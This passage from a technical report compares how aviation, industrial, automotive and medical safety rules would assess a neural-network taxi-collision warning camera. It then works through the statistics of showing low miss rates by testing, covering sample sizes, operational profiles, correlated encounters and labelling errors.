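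Training receives even less attention. Dmitriev and colleagues moved it from the software process to system engineering, where the main standard is ARP4754A. They describe its objectives as black-box goals that do not depend on the technology. A developer could therefore train on pictures from a single sunny airport and still meet every objective in both standards, as long as the finished camera passed its tests. Quality assurance would confirm only that the team had followed its plans, not that the plans were adequate.

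Regulators can best intervene at the planning stage. DO-178C requires applicants to describe anything unusual about their project in their plans, and Dmitriev and colleagues include the traceability and coverage problems in what to declare. A regulator who reads that the weights are untraceable can ask for evidence about the training data before the developers have collected any.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

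EASA has written objectives to fill these gaps. It told aviation directors in September 2026 that using AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that its own work concentrates on the additional evidence AI requires. The most detailed finished version of its objectives is the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in how a network learned from data.

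EASA adjusts the objectives according to the assurance level and the AI level, which describes how much authority the system has. The taxi camera is at the lowest AI level, 1A, because it only adds to what the pilots perceive. The two levels are largely independent, so a system that only assists people can still be safety-critical.

For each assurance level, EASA marks an objective as to be satisfied, to be satisfied with independent checking, or left to the applicant's discretion. Applicants should confirm with EASA how the objectives are marked at Level D, especially since the next issue may change this, but those that matter most for output evidence appear to divide as follows.

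| Subject | Expected at Level D | Apparently at the applicant's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Measure it on separate test data, and test the network against its requirements | Give a mathematical bound on how well the network generalises |
| Stability | Show that the trained network is stable throughout its operating domain | Show that the learning algorithm is stable |
| Adverse conditions | Test the network's robustness | |
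| Explanation | Record data in service so that investigators can explain the system's behaviour later | Provide explanations for engineers and other specialists |
| Monitoring | | Report confidence, and monitor inputs and outputs in use |

If this reading is right, EASA expects output and process evidence at Level D and leaves most internal evidence to the developers. It would still require more than DO-178C does. The applicant has to collect data that match the operating domain, check the labels against stated quality requirements, and keep the training and test data separate. Pictures from only one sunny airport, for example, would not meet the operating-domain requirement.

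The stability objective may be the hardest to meet by testing. A stable network keeps the same answer when the picture changes trivially, such as from slight sensor noise. EASA wants the verification to cover the whole operating domain, but the taxi camera's domain contains more possible pictures than anyone could test. The developers can only sample it, for instance by adding noise to pictures from every combination of lighting, weather and distance.

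A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than it did in training. In the simplest version, the training algorithm chooses among M possible networks using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network it chooses satisfies:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound gets worse as M grows, because an algorithm with more networks to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the training data by luck. Suppose the camera's network has a million 32-bit weights. Then M is 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln M is about 22 million. To keep the last term below 0.01 at 95% confidence, the developers would need about 110 billion independent training examples.

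Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds, but a test is simpler. Once the developers stop changing the network and run it on new encounters, M is 1, and the same formula requires about 15,000 examples. Methods designed for rare failures need far fewer. Leaving the bound optional at Level D therefore reduces assurance only slightly, as long as the test encounters are new to the network and represent real use.

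The concept paper also includes an objective that the system should bear "no risk of creating over-reliance". A warning device that usually works cannot meet this objective literally. A more realistic response is to test in a simulator whether pilots keep up their own lookout, as in the trial needed to defend Level D for the taxi camera.

### EASA's limits on criticality

EASA will initially refuse networks at Levels A and B, because industry has little experience with the agency's guidance and some of the hardest objectives still lack an accepted means of compliance. This restriction does not affect the taxi camera, whose level is well below B.

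A second restriction could matter more. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give one part a lower level than the whole system if an independent part would catch its failures. EASA does not allow this for parts inside what it calls an AI/ML constituent, the group of components that contains the network. If the hazard assessment put the camera at Level C, its developers could not return the network to Level D by adding a backup inside that group.

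The proposed third issue may relax the rules in another way. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the issue's opening chapters, reports that an applicant who shows a net safety benefit could have the required level reduced by one. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to catastrophic failures, and no level could fall below a set floor.

This would be a considerable change, since a camera that prevents many collisions currently gets no credit for doing so. Under the proposal, the prevented collisions could count, but the developers would need good evidence that pilots' reduced vigilance does not cancel the benefit.

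Comments on the third issue closed on 12 August 2026, according to EASA. This issue also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, but neither extension matters for the taxi camera.

### The proposed European rules

Concept papers are not law, so EASA currently applies their objectives through conditions it agrees for individual projects. It began turning them into general rules on 10 November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

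EASA told Halldale that the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would prohibit learning in service. Developers could still retrain a network on the ground and release it through a controlled change. The taxi camera's weights are frozen, so it would comply with the ban on learning in service.

The proposal does not yet specify how the camera's developers can get approval. It sets out a general framework for all of aviation, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect that framework to the rules for each field, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. In September 2026, EASA still described the first one as a proposal. Until the rules are final, a European applicant has to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project.

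### The draft industry standard

ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is the document most likely to replace these individual agreements. A joint committee has been working on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its draft covers networks up to Level C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Developers must still carry out a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment assigns Level A or B.

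The draft adds a stage between system engineering and software development, with its own objectives for data, training and verification. Dmitriev and colleagues also placed training above the software process, but they had no dedicated standard for it. At Level D, the new stage would require someone to examine the training data. At Level C, it would provide a route that DO-178C alone does not.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based. They treat a machine-learning system as safe if it reaches performance thresholds that allow an accepted amount of error. A network that misses 8 encounters in 1,000 can therefore be correct if the requirement allows 10. This is close to the reasoning behind the taxi camera's requirement and has the same weakness. A threshold's usefulness depends on the quantity it applies to, and a threshold for frame accuracy would not limit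 missed encounters.

The first issue leaves out human factors, so developers who comply with it will still need separate evidence that pilots keep looking outside. A report on human factors is in preparation.

Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's WG-114, the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Dmitriev and colleagues based their argument on existing standards because they expected a new one to take years.

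### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started from individual applications instead of a general framework, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace. An applicant with an unusual design proposes a way to show compliance, and the FAA records what it accepts in an issue paper. It has already written one for a Level D network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes.

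The FAA published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a strategy that the agency intends to update, and it contains no detailed certification rules. The taxi camera fits the FAA's plan to use existing methods wherever they work and to start with networks that no longer learn and with uses of low criticality, such as Level D advisory functions.

The roadmap looks less favourable to output testing where it cautions against treating AI as a person. The FAA holds AI's designers responsible for it, and expects applicants to show that its decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The approval of the Collins method suggests that, at Level D, the FAA accepts tests linking a network's outputs to its requirements as enough traceability. No large network could pass if each weight had to correspond to a requirement.

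The FAA also has a reservation about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network that ends up in the aircraft. It expects applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of the finished model and to supply evidence for each:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data.
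- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its operating domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of how wrong the model will be in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the valid range of inputs.

The taxi camera's developers could measure the first five items on the FAA's list by running the network, but would need data records for the sixth. Output evidence could therefore cover an unusually large share of the list.

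The FAA's definition of "unintended behaviour" has a gap because it covers only what a model does outside its operating domain. A camera that has learned to detect flashing beacons may miss a truck without one on an ordinary taxiway in good weather. That miss does not count as unintended behaviour because the truck is inside the operating domain. It can appear only as part of the expected error, and only if the test recordings include trucks without beacons.

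## What industrial, automotive and medical rules require

If the taxi camera's developers sold their network unchanged to a maker of factory trucks and then to a carmaker, they would have to justify it under different rules each time. Makers of medical devices face the same decision about internal evidence, and their regulator has already cleared more than a thousand AI devices.

### IEC 61508 and AI at SIL 1

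The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software part mentions AI in one row of a table of design techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

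The row's title is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which is narrower than that reading suggests. The row covers AI that keeps a system running when another part fails, such as a network that notices a failing sensor and supplies an estimate in its place. The taxi camera's network performs the main function, so the row does not apply to it.

The standard's advice on ordinary software is of little use here either. At SIL 1 it highly recommends tests that enter every function in the code and recommends, less strongly, tests that run every statement. Running a neural network on a single photograph would achieve both. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software whose internal structure nobody can analyse.

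### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, to fill this gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. TR 5469 sorts AI by how a safety system uses it and by whether engineers have methods to show that the AI is safe. The examples below are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
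|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The camera applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for faults in the brake sensors |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function | A network helps engineers tune the braking software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera adds warnings to a lookout that is already adequate |
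| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | The camera counts vehicles for airport statistics |

The taxi camera fits level C only if the pilots' lookout keeps the risk acceptable without it, so this classification depends on the same simulator evidence as Level D does in aviation. The camera could hardly qualify as a SIL 1 function in its own right. Pilots need it far more often than once a year, so IEC 61508 would rate it by failures per hour. On two-hour flights it may miss 0.01 vehicles per hour, a thousand times the SIL 1 limit.

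The technology classes describe the methods available. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods to demonstrate the required properties. Nobody knows of adequate methods for Class III. A single component can span several classes. For example, the library that multiplies the taxi camera's matrices could be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

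This classification applies even to low-criticality components. At every usage level from A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no accepted approach for Class III, and it allows only networks that do not learn in service. The camera's developers would therefore have to show that their network belongs in Class II, by listing the properties it needs and agreeing on methods and acceptance criteria for each. Statistical test results can form part of that case. The document also mentions them as possible justification for Class III, which is hard to reconcile with its table.

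TR 5469 states that better accuracy in a model's outputs suggests better quality but is "not generally enough" to ensure the required safety properties. It describes two ways to strengthen the case. Engineers can analyse the trained model until they understand its behaviour, which would in theory move it into Class I, or they can examine how people built it and chose the data. Most of the advice concerns the second approach because the first is usually harder.

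TR 5469 also calls it impractical to require a sufficient explanation for every Class II system. Heat maps of a network's internal units can help engineers find the cause of a decision. But an explanation based on the middle layers cannot justify safety by itself, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it. Internal evidence is therefore useful support at any SIL but is not required for approval.

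Ladkin points out that TR 5469 contains only guidance and is not binding, although courts may still treat such a document as a statement of how the profession thinks things should be done. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that a program consults for predictions. This description fits the taxi camera, but Ladkin objects that it does not fit the adaptive flight controllers that NASA tested, whose networks modify control commands.

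ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that turns the guidance into requirements. They report that they registered the part containing the requirements in May 2024 and closed voting on a committee draft of the part containing examples in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on TS 22440. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class I software, and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, though a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC (2026) lists the final vote on the new edition as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 is published after the new edition, developers of Class II networks will at first lack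 some of the requirements they need to apply it.

### Operating history as evidence

IEC 61508 has an annex on judging existing software by its record in use, which is purely output evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and wrote a replacement. Their tables show how many demands or hours without failure support each failure limit.

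| Failure limit | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 demands (SIL 1) | 30 demands | 46 demands |
| 1 in 100 demands (SIL 2) | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands (SIL 3) | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (SIL 1, continuous use) | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |

The numbers come from a short probability formula. Thirty demands is a modest test for a rarely used SIL 1 function, but one in continuous use needs 300,000 hours, which is about 34 years on one machine or four months on a hundred.

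The record counts only if each demand behaves like an independent trial with the same chance of failure, somebody detects every failure, and future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The old records don't contain that combination, but if it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its perfect history. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

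Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new input distributions be identical, not just similar. The mathematics requires only that past and future encounters come from the same mix of conditions, which is still demanding for a network that moves from one airport to another. Ladkin and Littlewood sometimes take the requirement to mean that the same inputs must recur, which would rule out any camera, since no camera records exactly the same picture twice.

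They conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, and that assessors usually also need to know something about the software's design. They consider design knowledge alone "rarely if ever sufficient" too. They see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2 and above, so SIL 1 is the level where output evidence is most likely to provide most of the support for a safety argument. IEC is revising the annex for the third edition and has moved related requirements on reusing software into the main text of the software part.

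### Road vehicles

Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control), then add the scores. A total of 10 gives a grade of ASIL D, and 7 gives ASIL A. Below 7, the hazard is graded QM (quality management), and ordinary quality procedures suffice.

Suppose the carmaker uses the network to warn drivers in car parks about vehicles ahead. A collision would cause light injuries (severity 1), and the situation is common (exposure 4). If at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm when the warning fails, controllability scores 1 and the total is 6, which is QM. If only 90% could, controllability scores 2 and the total is 7, which is ASIL A. ISO 26262 thus attaches a percentage to the human safeguard, which a carmaker can measure in a trial with drivers, whereas aviation rules leave the safeguard's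 value largely to judgement.

At the lowest grade, ISO 26262 is stricter than DO-178C about the internals of ordinary software. It highly recommends tests that run every statement at ASIL A, whereas DO-178C has no objective for code coverage at Level D. ISO 26262 sets no target for the rate of random hardware failures at ASIL A.

A larger difference is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera system may miss a dark truck even when its code runs correctly and its weights are the ones the developers installed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun on a wet road. They test the scenarios they know to be dangerous, then use further driving and simulation to estimate the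 remaining risk from scenarios they have not thought of.

ISO 21448 has no ASILs. The developer sets an acceptable level of risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours on public roads without a dangerous miss. A function that ISO 26262 classes as QM can therefore need a substantial test programme under ISO 21448. This makes sense for neural networks because most of their errors are poor performance rather than malfunctions.

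ISO/PAS 8800:2024 connects the two standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Developers derive the network's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle, and keep checking performance after release. They then write an assurance argument, a structured explanation of how the evidence shows that the network is safe enough. Explanations of the network's behaviour can support this argument, but the document does not require a fixed amount of explanation for every network.

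### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route does not require prospective validation, in which researchers follow new patients. The article also warns that gaps in evidence can spread, because a device with little clinical testing can become the comparison for the next one.

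For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA's regulation calls for a description of the algorithm's main parts and limitations, and tests of whether the device improves the performance of the people reading the images. A comparable test of the taxi camera would measure how many vehicles both the pilots and the camera miss, which the limit of 1 miss in 100 does not cover.

The agency also has a rough equivalent of assurance levels. If a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury, the manufacturer submits the detailed software design and the records of low-level tests. Otherwise the manufacturer submits basic documentation, which includes test results for the complete system, and keeps the detailed design in its own files. As at Level D, the regulator can then clear the device without reviewing the software's detailed design.

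Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a network that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it meets stated limits on a fixed test set. A change that stays within the plan needs no new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and TechTarget describes the recommendations in FDA guidance from that time as non-binding. The arrangement relies heavily on evidence from testing outputs, since the FDA doesn't examine the new weights before the updated network is used on patients.

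### What device recalls show about testing

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether devices with less clinical evidence were recalled more often. They matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device's validation as none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial.

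Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Around 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalled devices with no validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 2.0 for those with a prospective trial and 1.9 for those tested on existing data.

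The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. In their comparison, Lee and colleagues also did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which can overheat or break however good the device's network is. Among the 903 devices that Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

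Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without a clinical study, 7.8% against 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for device type and reported problems, they estimated that devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. The most commonly reported problems for recalled devices involved how people used them.

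Clinical testing probably reduces recalls, though by less than the figure of 2.8 suggests. Neither study compared devices whose makers had examined the network's internals with those whose makers had not, so the recall data cannot show whether examining the internals would have prevented any of these failures.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess, or a safety component of one. The Act takes no account of SILs, ASILs or aviation levels, so a network with a minor safety role in a lift can be subject to the same legal requirements as one whose failure could kill. The Act separately lists safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply as high-risk.

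The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. The documentation must describe the system's general logic and main design choices, which a developer can do without explaining individual weights. These duties do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to their own regulators.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under other EU laws, as the National Law Review reported that month.

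### Where the industries differ on internal evidence

All these rules call for developers to test a network on data that represent its real use and to control any change to it after approval. None requires an explanation of every weight. They differ more in how much internal inspection they require for conventional software at the lowest grade. This affects the parity argument, which holds that a network should not need more internal evidence than conventional software with the same potential for harm.

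| Rules and grade | Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level D | No code coverage | Tests against requirements; EASA adds data records |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | Tests enter every function | No settled rule; TR 5469 suggests agreed methods for Class II |
| ISO 26262, ASIL A | Tests run every statement | ISO/PAS 8800 asks for an assurance argument |
| FDA, basic documentation | Detailed design stays with the manufacturer | Performance tests and a description of the algorithm |

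The parity argument is strong under the FDA's basic documentation, as it is in aviation. It is weaker for cars, because engineers run every line of an ASIL A program during testing, and the same test of a network's code reveals almost nothing. A carmaker could reasonably ask the camera's developers to replace that evidence with something else, such as more test encounters, better data records or an analysis of what the network responds to. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice to the developer, who has to defend it in the assurance argument.

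## Calculating how much testing is enough

The taxi camera may miss at most 1 encounter in 100, and its developers must show this at 95% confidence. The simplest test is to run the frozen network on a fixed number of encounters and accept it only if it misses none.

Suppose the camera's true miss rate is p and every encounter is a separate trial with the same chance of a miss. The camera detects the vehicle in one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in all of n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test is long enough if a camera right at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

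(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 298.1, so the developers need 299 encounters without a miss. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a camera that passed is good. If a team built only bad cameras, a few would pass by luck, and every camera that passed would be bad.

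### Allowing for a few misses

This test also rejects many good cameras. A network that truly misses 1 encounter in 200, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 encounters without a miss only about 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). The developers can reduce this risk with a longer test that allows up to k misses. They need the smallest n for which a camera at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

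Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters are the misses.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | nearly 100% |

All four tests protect the pilots equally well against a camera that misses more than 1% of encounters. The longer tests mainly help the developers, by making it less likely that an acceptable camera fails. A team that expects a miss rate of 0.1% can reasonably choose 473 encounters. A team that expects 0.5% would have almost a 1 in 4 chance of failing even with 1,693 encounters, and may find it cheaper to improve the network first.

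The developers must choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 encounters, extend the test to 473 if they see one miss, and to 628 if they see two. A camera whose miss rate is exactly at the limit then has three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%, even though each stage would be a valid test on its own.

The developers also have to test the limit of 1 false warning per 10 flights. By the rule of three, 30 flights without a false warning would be enough. But at two encounters per flight, they already need about 150 flights to collect 299 encounters. A camera at the limit would average 15 false warnings over those flights, and they can allow up to 8.

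### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

If the permitted failure rate is per hour, the same reasoning gives a test length, in hours, of about 3 divided by that rate. The table shows the results for the aviation targets, using an invented fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
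|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | about 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes a similar calculation for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate. The paper classes failure rates above 10⁻³ per hour as "low reliability". The taxi camera's limit of 0.01 misses per hour on a two-hour flight is in this range.

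Faster testing helps if the system rarely receives inputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. The taxi camera also has few demands, about one encounter per flight hour, and a computer can replay recordings quickly. But showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 3 billion different encounters, and replaying the same few thousand recordings would not provide them. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making six flights a day, would need almost 700 years to record that many encounters, but less than an hour to record 299.

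In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To expect a billion hours of correct operation, the assessor would therefore have to observe about a billion. The 10⁻⁹ target is nevertheless reasonable. It leaves about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

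They then asked whether a good development record could fill the gap. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, which is far too high for a system whose failure might kill everyone on board.

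Developers of conventional Level A software rely on traceability and structural coverage instead, although these do not measure a failure rate either. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled their summary of the aviation position: regulators require a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove it, accept some other, insufficient method. Developers of neural networks lack even traceability and structural coverage, but at Level D they can measure the failure rate directly.

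There is no fixed failure rate below which testing stops being feasible. Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they object to readers who credit them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. A year of failure-free flying for a Level C target is expensive but possible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though it is hardest to do there.

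### Matching the operational profile

The figure of 299 encounters is correct only if the test encounters have the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose the camera misses 0.5% of vehicles by day and 5% at night. If 2% of the test encounters are at night, it will miss 0.59% on average and may well pass. For an airline that does 40% of its taxiing at night, the same network would miss 2.3% of vehicles, more than twice the limit.

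*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how a language model's reliability depends on its mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. If nine-tenths of its work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, it would be right about 87% of the time. With those proportions reversed, it would be right about 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both tests, so the mix mattered much less.

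The developers must therefore either select test encounters in the same proportions as in real use or correct for the difference afterwards. A list of conditions is not enough, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues the same for autonomous vehicles.

### Correlated frames and encounters

The formula also assumes that test results are independent of each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that change gradually can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, a failure can corrupt the program's memory, and conditions can become steadily harder. For example, a white truck in front of a white hangar may be invisible to the taxi camera for the whole encounter.

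Suppose the developers have 300 encounters with 30 frames each, or 9,000 frames, and the correlation between errors in two frames of the same encounter is 0.8. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 9,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.8) ≈ 370

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same encounter. The 9,000 frames provide little more evidence than 300 independent frames would, one from each encounter. If the network classified every frame correctly, a developer who treated the frames as independent would claim an error rate below 1 in 3,000, but the evidence only supports a claim that it is below about 1 in 120. The second figure is approximate because the formula was designed for averages rather than failure-free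 tests.

Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of this problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) likewise counts each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as one trial, not each camera or radar sample. But encounters can be correlated too. If the 299 encounters come in groups of ten, each from one airport on one night, and the correlation within a group is 0.2, they provide only as much evidence as about 107 independent encounters. A test with no misses then shows a miss rate below about 2.8%, not 1%.

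More testing of the same kind may not help. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent can be that a system meets a 1 in 100 limit, the same as the taxi camera's. As failure-free results accumulate, the guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. Ten thousand consecutive encounters without a miss may mean that the camera is excellent or that conditions were easy throughout. Confidence falls because an assessor who takes the second explanation seriously has to worry about it more as the run gets longer. Encounters from different airports, seasons and times of day make that explanation less plausible.

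### Errors in the oracle

Errors in the oracle also change how many encounters the test needs. Suppose the labellers notice only 80% of the camera's misses. A camera that truly misses 1% will then appear to miss 0.8%, and a clean run of 299 encounters shows only that the true rate is below about 1.25%. The developers would need 373 encounters to show 1%:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 373

This correction requires a good estimate of the 80%.

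False labels hurt the developers instead, because they can make a good camera fail the test. If 1 in 200 encounters labelled as containing a vehicle doesn't contain one, a perfect camera has a 22% chance of passing the 299-encounter test, the same as a camera that misses 1 real vehicle in 200.

Label errors matter more as large tests become easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could by then run very large simulated tests, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. Testing more encounters reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the errors of a labeller who consistently overlooks dark tugs.

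### Retrained networks and reused test sets

If the camera's network misses a truck in encounter 250 and the developers retrain it, they cannot count the first 249 successes toward the new network's record. The new network may detect that truck but miss others that the old one detected.

Reliability growth models are meant to take some account of repairs. They fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers fix faults, then use it to predict the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each improvement took longer than the last because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Most of these models also assume that repairs introduce no new faults. That is hard to believe of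 retraining, which can change every weight in the network.

The test set must also be new to the developers. Suppose they train ten networks that all miss exactly 1% of vehicles, test each on 299 encounters and keep any that passes. If the networks' misses are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Networks tested on the same encounters will probably share some misses, which lowers that chance, but it can still be well above 5%. The chance of passing also rises, more gradually, when a team looks at its test results, adjusts the network and tests it again on the same recordings.

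### Conservative Bayesian inference

Many people want to know how likely the camera is to meet its limit, given that it passed the test. Bayesian inference can calculate this, but it requires a prior distribution, which is the probability the assessor gave each possible miss rate before the test. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and the result depends heavily on it when the test produces few or no failures.

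Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. The assessor also gives a floor, the lowest failure rate that is credible at all. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If there are no failures, this worst case puts probability θ exactly on the target and the rest just above the limit:

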